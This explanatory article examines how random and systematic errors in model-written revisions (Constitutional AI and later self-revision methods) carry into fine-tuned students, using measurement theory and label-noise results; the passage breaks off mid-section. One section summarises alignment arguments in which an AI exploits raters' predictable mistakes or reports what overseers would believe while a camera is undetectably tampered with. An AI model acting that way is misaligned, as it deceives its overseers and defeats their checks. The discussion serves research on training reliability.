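# Random and systematic errors in model-written revisions used as fine-tuning data

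## How a model's revisions become its training data

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which gives it a general command of language. They then train it on smaller sets of chosen examples to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. People can write these examples, but good answers are slow and expensive to write, so developers also use models to produce them.

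In one method, based on self-revision, a model writes a *draft* answer to a prompt, criticises it and rewrites it. The rewritten answer, or *revision*, becomes an example for further training. The model that writes the revisions is the *reviser*, and the model that trains on them is the *student*. Both usually start from the same base model, so the new examples don't come from a stronger teacher or a human expert. Where a revision improves on the draft, the student can learn to give the better answer at the first attempt. But many revisions contain faults of their own, and the student trains on those too.

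### One prompt, from draft to training example

The best-known version of the method comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The assistant that wrote and revised the drafts had been trained only to be helpful, so its drafts were often harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app in its draft.

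The researchers then append a fixed instruction to identify ways in which the model's last answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes in its critique that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. Given a second fixed instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The two instructions together make up one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen such principles, which they called a constitution, and drew one at random for each round. Because a revision has the same form as a draft, they could repeat the process on it, and they ran four rounds on every prompt.

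Each training example consists of the original prompt and the revision, without the draft or the critique. In one, a user asks about the neighbour's wifi and the assistant declines straight away. The method is useful because the student learns to give the revised answer without going through a critique first. However, the training data doesn't record why the reviser changed the draft or whether the critique had any merit.

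The scale rules out reading everything. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harm, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest. Four revisions each makes about 731,000 revisions, and those from all four rounds went into training. The researchers mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the student would stay useful. Their student started from a pretrained model, one step further back than the helpful assistant that had written the revisions. (A second stage of the method trains on a model's comparisons between pairs of answers, and involves no revisions.)

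The 2022 recipe is still in use. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses the same steps, with a critique that must list the required changes and a reviser that may use only that critique. Its fine-tuning data also consists of the initial prompt and the revised answer. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter model with the 2022 recipe as a baseline for their own method. In their method, the model decides whether to keep or revise its draft, and the training example contains the draft and the critique as well as the final answer.

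### What fine-tuning does with a revision

Supervised fine-tuning is further training that raises the probability the student gives to a set of example answers. It works by lowering a number called the loss. For *N* stored pairs, with prompt *x* and revision *y*, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters and *p* is the probability that the student gives to the whole revision after reading the prompt. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, write the same quantity as an average over the dataset, which changes only its scale. An answer with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and an answer with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on whatever the student did not already expect.

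The probability of a long answer is tiny, so in practice the calculation runs token by token. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the revision.

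The formula has no term for the quality of a revision. If the student assigns the same low probability to a needed correction and a pointless disclaimer, the two add equally to the loss, and training pushes the student equally strongly to reproduce them.

The loss is calculated from probabilities, but a model in use has to produce specific words, which it can choose in two main ways. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step, so, as *SecInfer* (2025) notes, it gives the same response to a given prompt each time. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values shift more probability to the likeliest tokens.

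The choice between sampling and greedy decoding can hide a fault or exaggerate it. Suppose that at the end of an answer, a model gives probability 0.3 to a token that opens a disclaimer and 0.7 to stopping. About three in ten sampled answers will include the disclaimer, but no greedy ones will. If training raises the disclaimer token's probability to 0.6, about six in ten sampled answers will include the disclaimer, and so will every greedy one.

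Sampling also shapes the training data before fine-tuning begins. Bai and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 throughout, so chance affected the draft, the critique and the revision, as well as the choice of principle. A second run on the same prompt would very likely have produced a different revision.

### A current method with a checker

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) applies self-revision to mathematics and programming, where software can check a final answer. It uses no written principle. After the check, the model receives its draft back with one of two fixed sentences. If the draft is wrong, the sentence states that the response is incorrect and that the model will start over. If the draft is right, the sentence is a request to rephrase it.

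In the first phase the model answered 10,000 questions once each, got roughly half right, and revised every draft three times. He and colleagues kept only revisions that ended in a correct answer, which gave them 6,000 training examples. The draft stays in each example. One part of the loss trains the model to write the revision given the prompt, the draft and the fixed sentence. The other part trains it to write the draft, the fixed sentence and the revision given only the prompt.

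In the second phase, the student's input no longer includes a draft. The student answers a new question, and a frozen copy of the model from the first phase receives that answer and the checker's verdict. At each position in the answer, the frozen copy computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Neither model writes out a revision. After training, the student answers from the prompt alone, as in *Constitutional AI*. The two models that He and colleagues tested gained about ten percentage points in average accuracy.

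The checker is the main safeguard that the 2022 pipeline lacked. On an arithmetic puzzle, He and colleagues found that filtered revisions trained a better model than unfiltered ones. But a check on the final answer doesn't assess tone, length or hedging, and it passes faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Most questions that people ask an assistant have no such checker.

### Where errors enter

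Errors can enter at the critique step. Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, and reported that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often made "inaccurate or overstated criticisms", though they gave no count. Their appendix prints one full example, in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first critique rightly objects to a draft full of shoplifting tips, and the first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect, but the revision changes the wording anyway. The third critique asks for stronger terms and a mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already included, and the revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation had not mentioned children, and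 the final revision drops the point about the law. One of the sixteen principles, which are drawn at random, asks about suitability for children, so that draw may well explain the last critique and revision.

The wording of the instructions encourages such critiques. Under several of the principles, the model has to give the specific ways in which the answer is harmful, or the strongest argument that it was, which presupposes a fault. Under others, it only has to say whether something is wrong. Bai and colleagues partly offset this with five worked examples in the prompt. In two of them, the critique is favorable and the revision repeats the draft word for word. Bell and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to encourage revision, so they removed some of the examples in which the model kept its draft, until two thirds of their first-phase data contained a revision. After the full training, their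 models revised more than 90% of the time on the test prompts, although many of those prompts were chosen to provoke conflict with the principles.

Newer models also report faults that do not exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for rejecting correct programs, which include requirements that nobody had set, runtime errors for which there was no evidence, and complaints about speed where the task did not mention it. In *PatRe* (2026), a test of models as patent examiners, models over-scrutinise valid applications and cite nonexistent defects to justify rejection. Both papers study judgements of other people's material, so they show that over-criticism is common but not how often it spoils a model's revision of its own draft.

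A sound critique can still lead to a bad revision. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 842 revisions that models wrote after feedback on a failed attempt. It found that 22% followed none of the feedback, 34% followed some of it and 44% followed all of it. In one case, the instructions required a career adviser to decline off-topic questions, and the feedback pointed out that the model had answered one. In later attempts, the model still answered it and changed only which side job it recommended. Even revisions that fixed every problem raised in the feedback often failed, because they broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met. The revisions were annotated by another model. Because every case began with a failure, the percentages describe hard cases more than typical ones. *Feedback Friction* (2025) had already found that models resisted high-quality feedback over several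 rounds.

Bai and colleagues encountered a cruder version of this problem, in which their model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision, or the reverse. A student model trained on critiques stored as answers would learn to reply to users by criticizing text they had never seen. The researchers also used the worked examples in the prompt to address this.

The reviser may also make changes that nobody asked for. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's comments. Some instructions allowed only grammar corrections or minimal edits. One student had written that the perks of the technology did not outweigh its cons, and a grammar edit reversed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The researchers also used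 numerical representations of the essays to measure how revision changed their meaning. The students' own revisions had made small changes in many directions, whereas the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. Students wrote these essays, not models, but the difference between scattered and aligned changes matters for any revision used as training data.

The 2022 method nevertheless worked. Bai and colleagues found the revisions generally less harmful than the drafts despite the poor critiques, and for large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to the harmlessness scores. Bad critiques apparently did little damage to harmlessness as measured. But those scores came from a model trained to predict which answers people judge less harmful, and they are unlikely to fall when a revision gains an unneeded warning or loses a useful detail. When the researchers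 scored the same revisions for helpfulness alone, the scores fell with further rounds of revision.

Two sets of revisions with the same error rate may train different student models. Suppose two teams each collect 10,000 revisions, and a careful reader finds a fault in 2,000 of each. In the first set, the faults have little in common. One revision drops a necessary caveat, another adds an unnecessary one, and wrong dates are too early about as often as too late. In the second set, all 2,000 flawed revisions end with the same needless advice to consult a professional. Both sets have a 20% error rate, and in both the loss treats every flawed revision as an answer to imitate.

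## What makes an error random or systematic

The needless advice at the end of 2,000 revisions in the second set is a systematic error, while the scattered faults in the first set are mostly random. Both terms come from the science of measurement. JCGM, the joint committee of international organisations that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part of an error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably, with an average generally taken to be zero. Training calls for slightly different definitions, because a student trains on one or a few revisions for each prompt, rather than repeating a measurement, and then has to answer prompts it has never seen.

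### Three parts of an error

The definitions need a feature of the answer that a reader can measure. Take hedges, which are phrases such as "this may vary" or "consult a professional". For each prompt, a careful reader decides how many hedges the answer warrants. The error of a revision is the number of hedges it contains minus that number, so one needless hedge gives an error of +1 and one missing hedge gives −1. If the reviser revises the same draft for prompt *i* many times, the error of the *k*-th revision is

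$$e_{ik} = b + u_i + s_{ik}$$

The *shared shift*, *b*, is the average error over all prompts and all the revisions that the reviser might write for them. The *prompt-specific error*, *u*, is the average error on one prompt minus the shared shift. It is the same for every revision written for that prompt, differs from prompt to prompt, and averages to zero over all prompts. The *sampling error*, *s*, is the rest of the error. It varies between revisions of the same draft and averages to zero for each prompt. The equation makes no assumption about the reviser, because any set of errors can be split this way.

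In the following invented example, four revisions stand in for a very large number.

| Topic of the prompt | Errors in four revisions | Average error | Prompt-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing two medicines | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | +2 |
| The date of a treaty | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The prospects of a new café | 0, −1, −2, −1 | −1 | −2 |

The shared shift is one extra hedge per answer, the average over all three prompts. The last revision about medicines has four needless hedges: one from the shared shift, two because the reviser is especially cautious on that prompt, and one by chance. The café answer warranted several hedges, and the reviser tends to delete one of them.

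Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what stays fixed when the revision is repeated. If the model wrote a new draft each time, chance variation between drafts would count as sampling error. With greedy decoding, the reviser would write the same revision every time, and the sampling error would become part of the prompt-specific error.

Other fields use similar models. The basic model in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) has a general mean, a component of bias for each laboratory and an error term, with laboratories in the place of prompts. For human judgement, strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises a scheme by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Occasion noise, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days, corresponds to sampling error. Pattern noise, which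 is variation in how individuals respond to specific cases, resembles prompt-specific error. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one judge passes harsher sentences than another. Harsh and lenient judges partly offset each other across a large court, but a single reviser that writes a whole dataset is like one judge who hears every case, so its usual severity becomes the shared shift.

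The shared shift is always systematic. An extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book compares this kind of bias to a team of shooters whose shots all land in the same area off the bull's-eye. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* points out that an observer would bet on the next shot landing there too. Sampling error is random because the prompt is the same whichever revision is sampled, so the student can't predict the error from the prompt.

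Prompt-specific error can be either. If the reviser over-hedges on medicine in general, the student can learn to do the same on a medical question it has never seen. If the reviser over-hedges on one medicine and under-hedges on another, with no pattern, the student has nothing to learn for a third. Splitting the term once more makes the boundary exact:

$$e_{ik} = \underbrace{b + g(x_i)}_{\text{systematic}} + \underbrace{r_i + s_{ik}}_{\text{random}}$$

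Here *g* is the part of the prompt-specific error that the student can predict from the prompt *x*, and *r* is the rest.

### Error rate, repetition and correlation

An error rate measures the share of faulty examples, but not the direction of the errors or where they occur. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, measured both the rate and the location of errors in several methods by which a model that answers questions about images can train itself without human labels. In their own method, the model invents questions and answers, then generates images to match. The rival methods reward the model for agreeing with its own majority answer or its own judgement. Another model judged 12% of the training signals wrong in their method, and between 33% and 38% in the rivals. In the rival methods, wrong signals were between 22 and 79 percentage points more common on questions the original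 model got wrong than on questions it got right. Methods with almost the same error rate therefore differed widely in how far their errors coincided with the model's existing mistakes. In their own method, wrong signals were 6.5 points less common on the questions the model got wrong. That method also gave the best results, but it had both fewer errors and less overlap with the model's existing mistakes, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

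A measure of total distance from the truth has a similar weakness, because it includes random scatter as well as bias. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained small text classifiers on labels from a language model. They divide the expected error into the gap between the truth and the labelling model, and the gap between the labelling model and what the classifier learns from a limited sample. More labels shrink only the second gap. Lu and Smith attribute the first to systematic bias, but under their formula a labelling model that chose wrongly one time in five by pure chance would also have a gap from the truth.

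Whether an error repeats is also a poor guide to whether it is systematic for training. By JCGM's definition, an error that recurs in every revision of one prompt is systematic, even if it follows no pattern across prompts. Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss (2025), in *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error*, defend that usage for clinical laboratories, where a bias that changes from day to day can look like random scatter in long-term quality-control data. They argue that the bias is still systematic because measurements repeated under constant conditions reveal it. That makes sense for a technician who can measure the same sample again. But a student model can't obtain another revision, and it carries over to new prompts only the patterns that run across the old ones. For training, a repeatable error without such a pattern therefore counts as random, although a student that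 sees the same examples often enough may memorise it for those prompts.

Knowing where errors occur also doesn't reveal their direction. Research on faulty labels distinguishes random flips from "instance-dependent" errors, which arise because people mislabel hard examples more often, according to *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021). A student might learn that revisions of medical answers are erratic without knowing whether the next one will contain too many hedges or too few.

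Errors can be correlated without favouring either direction. Suppose a pipeline draws one instruction for each batch of 500 prompts. An instruction to be cautious adds a hedge to every revision in one batch, and an instruction to be direct removes a hedge from every revision in the next. The errors are correlated within each batch, but over many batches they average to zero. Uncorrelated errors can still have a shared shift, because correlation measures how errors vary together around their average, and the shared shift is that average. For example, if each revision independently has a 50% chance of gaining a needless hedge, the errors are uncorrelated, but the shared shift is half a hedge per answer.

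Correlated errors can still shift a small dataset in one direction. If a team ran only the cautious batch, every example would have an extra hedge, and the student model would see none of the examples from the next batch, which would have erred in the opposite direction. The 2022 constitutional pipeline avoided this problem by drawing a new principle for each round of revision.

### A rule that the student cannot work out

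Suppose a bug in the pipeline computes a checksum, a number derived from every character of the prompt. The bug adds a hedge to the revision when the number is even and deletes one when it is odd. A programmer who found the bug could predict every error. But a student that can't compute the checksum sees extra hedges on about half the prompts and missing hedges on the rest, with nothing in the wording to separate them, so for that student the errors are random. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on arithmetic that contained errors from a fixed rule the models never learned, and those errors had much the same effect as random ones.

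This holds only if the bug adds hedges to some answers and removes them from others. If it only added hedges, the student could still learn the average effect, half a hedge per answer, even if it couldn't predict which prompts trigger the bug.

The same dataset can contain random errors for one student model and systematic errors for another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They argue that the structure of the errors has to be considered relative to the particular strong model. They conjecture that if two models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor's labels will generalise less well after training on them.

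Whether an error is random or systematic depends on the student's input as well as its ability. Suppose the reviser adds a hedge whenever the draft has none. The training examples in *Constitutional AI* leave out the draft, so the student can predict the added hedge only as far as it can guess the draft from the prompt. Bell et al. and He et al. keep the draft in their examples, so the student can learn the rule directly.

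The student and the reviser usually share a base model, so if a feature of a prompt makes the reviser cautious, the student probably represents that feature too. Prompt-specific errors are therefore more likely to be predictable in self-revision than in data from an unrelated source.

### One habit behind different mistakes

Whether errors look random also depends on how one describes them. Suppose a reviser changes the capital of Australia from Canberra to Sydney, the end of the First World War from 1918 to 1919, and the product of seven and eight from 56 to 54. The wrong answers have nothing in common, and over many such cases the wrong numbers may be too high as often as too low. A student can't learn from them what to say about the capital of Brazil. Yet each time, the reviser confidently replaced a correct answer with a false one. The shared shift may therefore be zero if the feature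 under study is the signed numerical error, but it is positive if the feature is the number of confident false statements.

What the student can learn depends on the training format. If the examples include the draft, it can learn to overturn correct answers. If they contain only the prompt and the revision, they don't show that an answer was overturned, but the student can learn to make confident statements where it should have expressed doubt.

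Mistakes in arithmetic can hide a common cause in the same way. A pupil who always calculates from left to right gets 18 instead of 2 for 8 − 2 × 3, and 7 instead of 11 for 8 + 6 ÷ 2. The same misconception makes one answer too high and the other too low. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, generated examples that link wrong answers to the misconceptions behind them. Training on these examples made models better at simulating the wrong answers that a given misconception produces, and at inferring the misconception from a wrong answer. A language model can thus learn a rule of this kind, at least when the training data is designed to show it.

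Sometimes a systematic error is visible in the outputs because the model repeats the same wrong answer. Kaya and colleagues found that their model often replied "unanswerable" to answerable questions about images, although the correct answers varied. On one set of questions, when they used a rival method that rewards the majority answer, "unanswerable" was the majority answer in 99.2% of training steps.

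Errors such as "Sydney" and "1919" can't be averaged, so they have to be sorted into categories. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, covers such cases in its definition of *systematic examination error*. In its example, the correct category is B, and each of two sets of examinations yields 29 results. Categories C and E are the systematic errors because C comes up nine times in each set and E four times in each. Category D comes up eight times in one set and never in the other. Whether an error counts as systematic depends on how the examiner defines the categories. Few false corrections would recur from prompt to prompt if they were sorted by the wrong answer they contain, but nearly all of them might fall into one group if they were sorted by tone.

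Any set of errors fits some loose description, if only that they are all errors. A shared property matters for training when the student can learn it from the examples and apply it to new prompts. Confident phrasing is easy to learn because it is visible in the text, but the student can learn falsehood as a shared property only if it has learned enough of the right answers to detect that the examples differ from them.

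### The argument in alignment writing

The claim that trained models learn regular errors has a history in writing about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this claim in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In point 20, he writes that people who rate a model's answers make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns their ratings faithfully will learn the errors too, because the best explanation of the ratings has to account for people's mistakes. If the system then seeks the highest possible rating, it will favour answers that people mistakenly rate highly.

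Yudkowsky presents this as a fact about the environment, not the learner. That is fair for the claim that the best predictor of the ratings includes the raters' errors. But the argument also assumes that training a particular model produces the best predictor, which is a separate claim. For such an ideal learner, every pattern in the prompt-specific error would count as systematic, including the checksum.

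*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through a related problem in more detail. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each plan it considers. Some plans would tamper with the camera in ways that people watching the footage couldn't detect. The developers therefore add a component called a reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on answers that people gave in simple cases. Training might produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the system has worked out about the room, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. If the people made no mistakes in the training cases, the two do equally well. If the people made mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

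An appendix narrows this claim to systematic errors, which makes it sounder. A human simulator can't predict careless slips that don't depend on the footage or the question, so it gains little from them. The appendix also quotes an earlier text by Yudkowsky, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, for the idea that the best classifier of a person's labels has to model that person.

Christiano and colleagues assume a learner that can simulate human reasoning, but they don't assume that training will always produce a simulator. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails. They also expect that if training had some built-in preference for the honest reporter, this preference could outweigh a small number of errors. For instance, if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, they think training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They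 consider flawed data more tractable than the lack of such a preference, whereas Yudkowsky counts systematic human error among the central difficulties.

Applying these arguments to self-revision means putting the reviser in the place of the human. The student can then learn to give the best answer it knows or to predict what the reviser would write, and the two differ wherever the reviser errs predictably. Supervised fine-tuning favours predicting the reviser, because the loss is lowest when the student matches the revisions exactly. As a first remedy for imperfect data, Christiano and colleagues suggest no longer imitating human answers exactly and penalising only answers that a person confidently judges to be worse. However, the last step of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which involves no search for the highest score.

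Some evidence contradicts the assumption that more capable learners copy more errors. Burns and colleagues found, to their surprise, that their strongest students imitated the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. They caution that their students may not have learned the features needed to imitate a weak model, whereas future systems will probably have a clear representation of human behaviour. A student that shares a base model with its reviser probably also has much of what it needs to imitate that reviser.

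## Why random errors can cancel out, and what exactly cancels

A student trains on the random errors in its data as well as the systematic ones. The random errors should do little harm because, over thousands of revisions, errors in one direction offset errors in the other, and the student learns what remains. For this to work, the errors must average to zero on each kind of prompt and be independent from one example to the next, there must be many examples, and the student must not memorise the errors one by one.

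### The average of 10,000 revisions

Suppose that every prompt warrants the same number of hedges, *h*, and that the student learns a single number, the average in its training data. Each revision contains *h* hedges plus the shared shift *b* plus a random error ε. The average over *N* revisions is

$$\bar{y} = h + b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i$$

Let σ be the standard deviation of the random errors, which is roughly their typical size. If the errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the sum of *N* errors has a variance of *N*σ² and a standard deviation of σ√*N*. Dividing the sum by *N* gives the average error, which has a standard deviation of σ/√*N*. With 10,000 revisions and a standard deviation of 2 hedges, the noise in the average is 2/100, or 0.02 hedges. The shared shift *b* is in every revision, so averaging doesn't reduce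 it. If *b* is 1, the student learns to write one hedge too many, and a larger dataset makes it learn that excess more exactly.

In a single revision, the noise is typically larger than the shift. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 31% of these revisions contain too few hedges, even though the reviser adds one too many on average. A developer who read only a handful of them might not notice that the reviser tends to add too many.

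A real student has billions of parameters instead of a single number, but its updates average in a similar way. Each training step combines the changes from a batch of examples. Revisions with a needless hedge raise the probability of hedging, and revisions missing a needed hedge lower it. If most revisions produce the same change, it accumulates over the run.

### Flipped answers

Many errors replace one answer with another, so there is no quantity to average. The simplest case has two possible answers. Suppose that on some kind of prompt, a careful writer would give answer A with probability *p*, which is above one half, and that the reviser flips the answer with probability *r*, whichever it is. The share of revisions with answer A is then

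$$q = p(1-r) + (1-p)r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2r)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *r* is below one half, A remains the more common answer, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2*r*. If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.3, the share of A falls from 90% to 66%. The flips don't cancel the way surplus and missing hedges do, because a flip can only turn a right answer into a wrong one.

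A smaller lead takes more data to detect. The noise in a share measured from *N* examples is at most 1/(2√*N*), so keeping the same ratio of lead to noise requires *N* to grow with the inverse square of the lead. A flip rate of *r* therefore multiplies the data needed by about 1/(1 − 2*r*)². The multiplier is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At 50%, the labels contain no information.

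Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general version of this result. In their illustration, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers from the records of past inspections. Some records are wrong because an inspector missed a hidden stash or someone planted contraband in an innocent traveller's bag. The official chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest records. The correct rule disagrees only with the wrong records, which make up a share *r* of the total. A rule that misjudges a share ε of travellers has a disagreement rate that is higher by ε(1 − 2*r*), and the official needs enough records to detect that difference. The official doesn't have to know the error rate, as long as it is below one half.

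Errors chosen to mislead are far more damaging. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of problems, no method can guarantee success once the rate of such errors reaches the learner's target error rate. With a target of 5%, a learner can overcome random flips in 30% of its examples, given enough data, but it can't overcome errors in 5% of them if an adversary chooses the errors. A reviser's systematic errors lie somewhere between these extremes, because they aren't random but the reviser doesn't choose them to mislead.

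Flips can also favour one answer, as Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Suppose a reviser deletes a needed disclaimer 10% of the time and adds a needless one 40% of the time. If a share *p* of some kind of prompt needs a disclaimer, the share of revisions with one is 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.5*p*, which is more than half when *p* exceeds 0.2. A student that picks the more common option will add a disclaimer even where only one prompt in four needs it, although both flip rates are below one half. The paper corrects for this by changing the loss. One version divides by one minus the sum of the two flip rates, which is 1 − 2*r* when both rates equal *r*. The corrected loss is right on average, but it is noisier because each example has a larger effect on it. The proofs assume known flip rates, but in the experiments the researchers chose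 the rates by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping those that worked best on data held back from training.

### Training matches the whole distribution

So far, the student has been assumed to give the more common answer. Supervised fine-tuning does not teach it to do so. If a share *q* of the revisions gives the right answer and the student gives that answer probability *p*, the average loss is

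$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression is zero when *p* equals *q*, and the loss is lowest there. If 40% of the revisions are right, a student that gives the right answer probability 0.4 has a loss of 0.67. A student that gives it probability 0.99 has a loss of 2.77, because it gives the wrong answer, which makes up 60% of the data, a probability of only 0.01. With more than two answers, the loss is again lowest when each answer's probability matches its share of the data.

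A student that has learned these probabilities and samples from them at temperature 1 makes mistakes as often as they appear in its training data, whether those mistakes are scattered or all alike. If the training data has no shared shift in the number of hedges, the errors in each direction cancel, and the student's answers contain the right number of hedges on average. But the student has also learned the spread, so a typical answer is still about two hedges off.

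*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proved that a student that perfectly matches the average of several sources can't outperform the best of them when it samples at temperature 1. It can at a low temperature, which works like a majority vote among the sources.

Whether the vote helps depends on how the errors are distributed among the wrong answers. Suppose two datasets each contain 1,000 differently worded questions about the capital of Australia, and 400 of the revisions in each correctly answer Canberra. In the first dataset, the other 600 are spread evenly over twelve wrong cities, 50 each. In the second, all 600 answer Sydney. If each city is a single token and the student matches the data exactly, its accuracy is as follows.

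| How the student answers | Errors spread over twelve cities | All errors on Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, Canberra's 0.4 in the first dataset becomes 0.16, and the twelve shares of 0.05 become 0.03 in total. In the second dataset, Canberra also has 0.16, but Sydney has 0.36.

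Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, calculated how many errors the vote can tolerate. With *K* possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right answer remains the most common until the error rate reaches (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 92% for the thirteen cities. If all the errors go to one wrong answer, the limit is 50%. These limits assume unlimited data, but concentrated errors also do more harm in small datasets. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found that wrong labels in 20% of examples lowered a small classifier's accuracy by 3.4 points when the wrong answers were chosen at random, and by 7.4 points when the wrong answer was always the option most easily confused with the right one.

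An experiment with invented facts closely resembles the case in the first column of the table. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts about a fictional world. For each remaining fact, an expert held a false belief drawn at random, such as the wrong country for a person. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs by these experts. With greedy decoding, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

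Real sources share some misconceptions, which limits the gain. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to predict the next move in online chess games, the first on players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. At a temperature near zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1,500, but the third did no better than the players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated one in this way. In positions common enough to compare, the third dataset also had the least varied moves. This pattern fits the theory, though it comes from only three models.

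Self-revision has only one source. Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperatures help in this case too, if the source's only mistakes are uniformly random. But if the mistakes are only sampling errors, a developer could avoid most of them by running the reviser with greedy decoding. Training can also act like a vote across different prompts, which also reduces prompt-specific errors that follow no pattern.

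Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can produce a wrong answer even when the right answer is the most common one in the data. Suppose the 400 correct revisions begin with "Canberra", while all 600 wrong ones begin with "The capital is" and then name one of the twelve cities. Because the wrong revisions share an opening, the student's most probable first token is "The", and every continuation of it in the data is false. This can happen at many points in a long answer.

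Greedy decoding can also hide systematic errors. If 30% of revisions end with a needless disclaimer, the error is systematic, but greedy decoding hides it because most revisions don't have one. Good results under greedy decoding therefore don't show that the errors in the data were random.

### Errors that average to zero only overall

A zero average over the whole dataset is not enough, because the student can learn opposite errors on different kinds of prompt.

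Angluin and Laird give a small example of how this can make a wrong rule fit the data better than the correct one. Two items both belong to the category that the learner has to identify. One makes up 10% of the examples and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while the other makes up 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is just under half. The correct rule accepts both items, so it disagrees with that 49.2%. A rule that accepts only the common item disagrees with 47.2% of the labels.

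Random errors don't always cancel out within each kind of prompt. An answer can't contain fewer than zero hedges, so when a prompt warrants none, any error in the count is a surplus. Suppose half the prompts warrant one hedge and half warrant none, and the reviser randomly gets the count wrong one time in five, writing one hedge instead of none or none instead of one. The average error is then +0.2 on prompts that warrant no hedge and −0.2 on the others. A student that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt can learn both averages, so for that student the errors are partly systematic. When it samples, it will hedge a little too often on prompts that warrant no hedge and not often enough on the others. Greedy decoding would correct both faults, because the right count is still the most common one on each kind of prompt.

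### Revisions that err together

The figure of 0.02 hedges assumes 10,000 independent errors. If the revisions come in batches of *m*, and the errors within a batch have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

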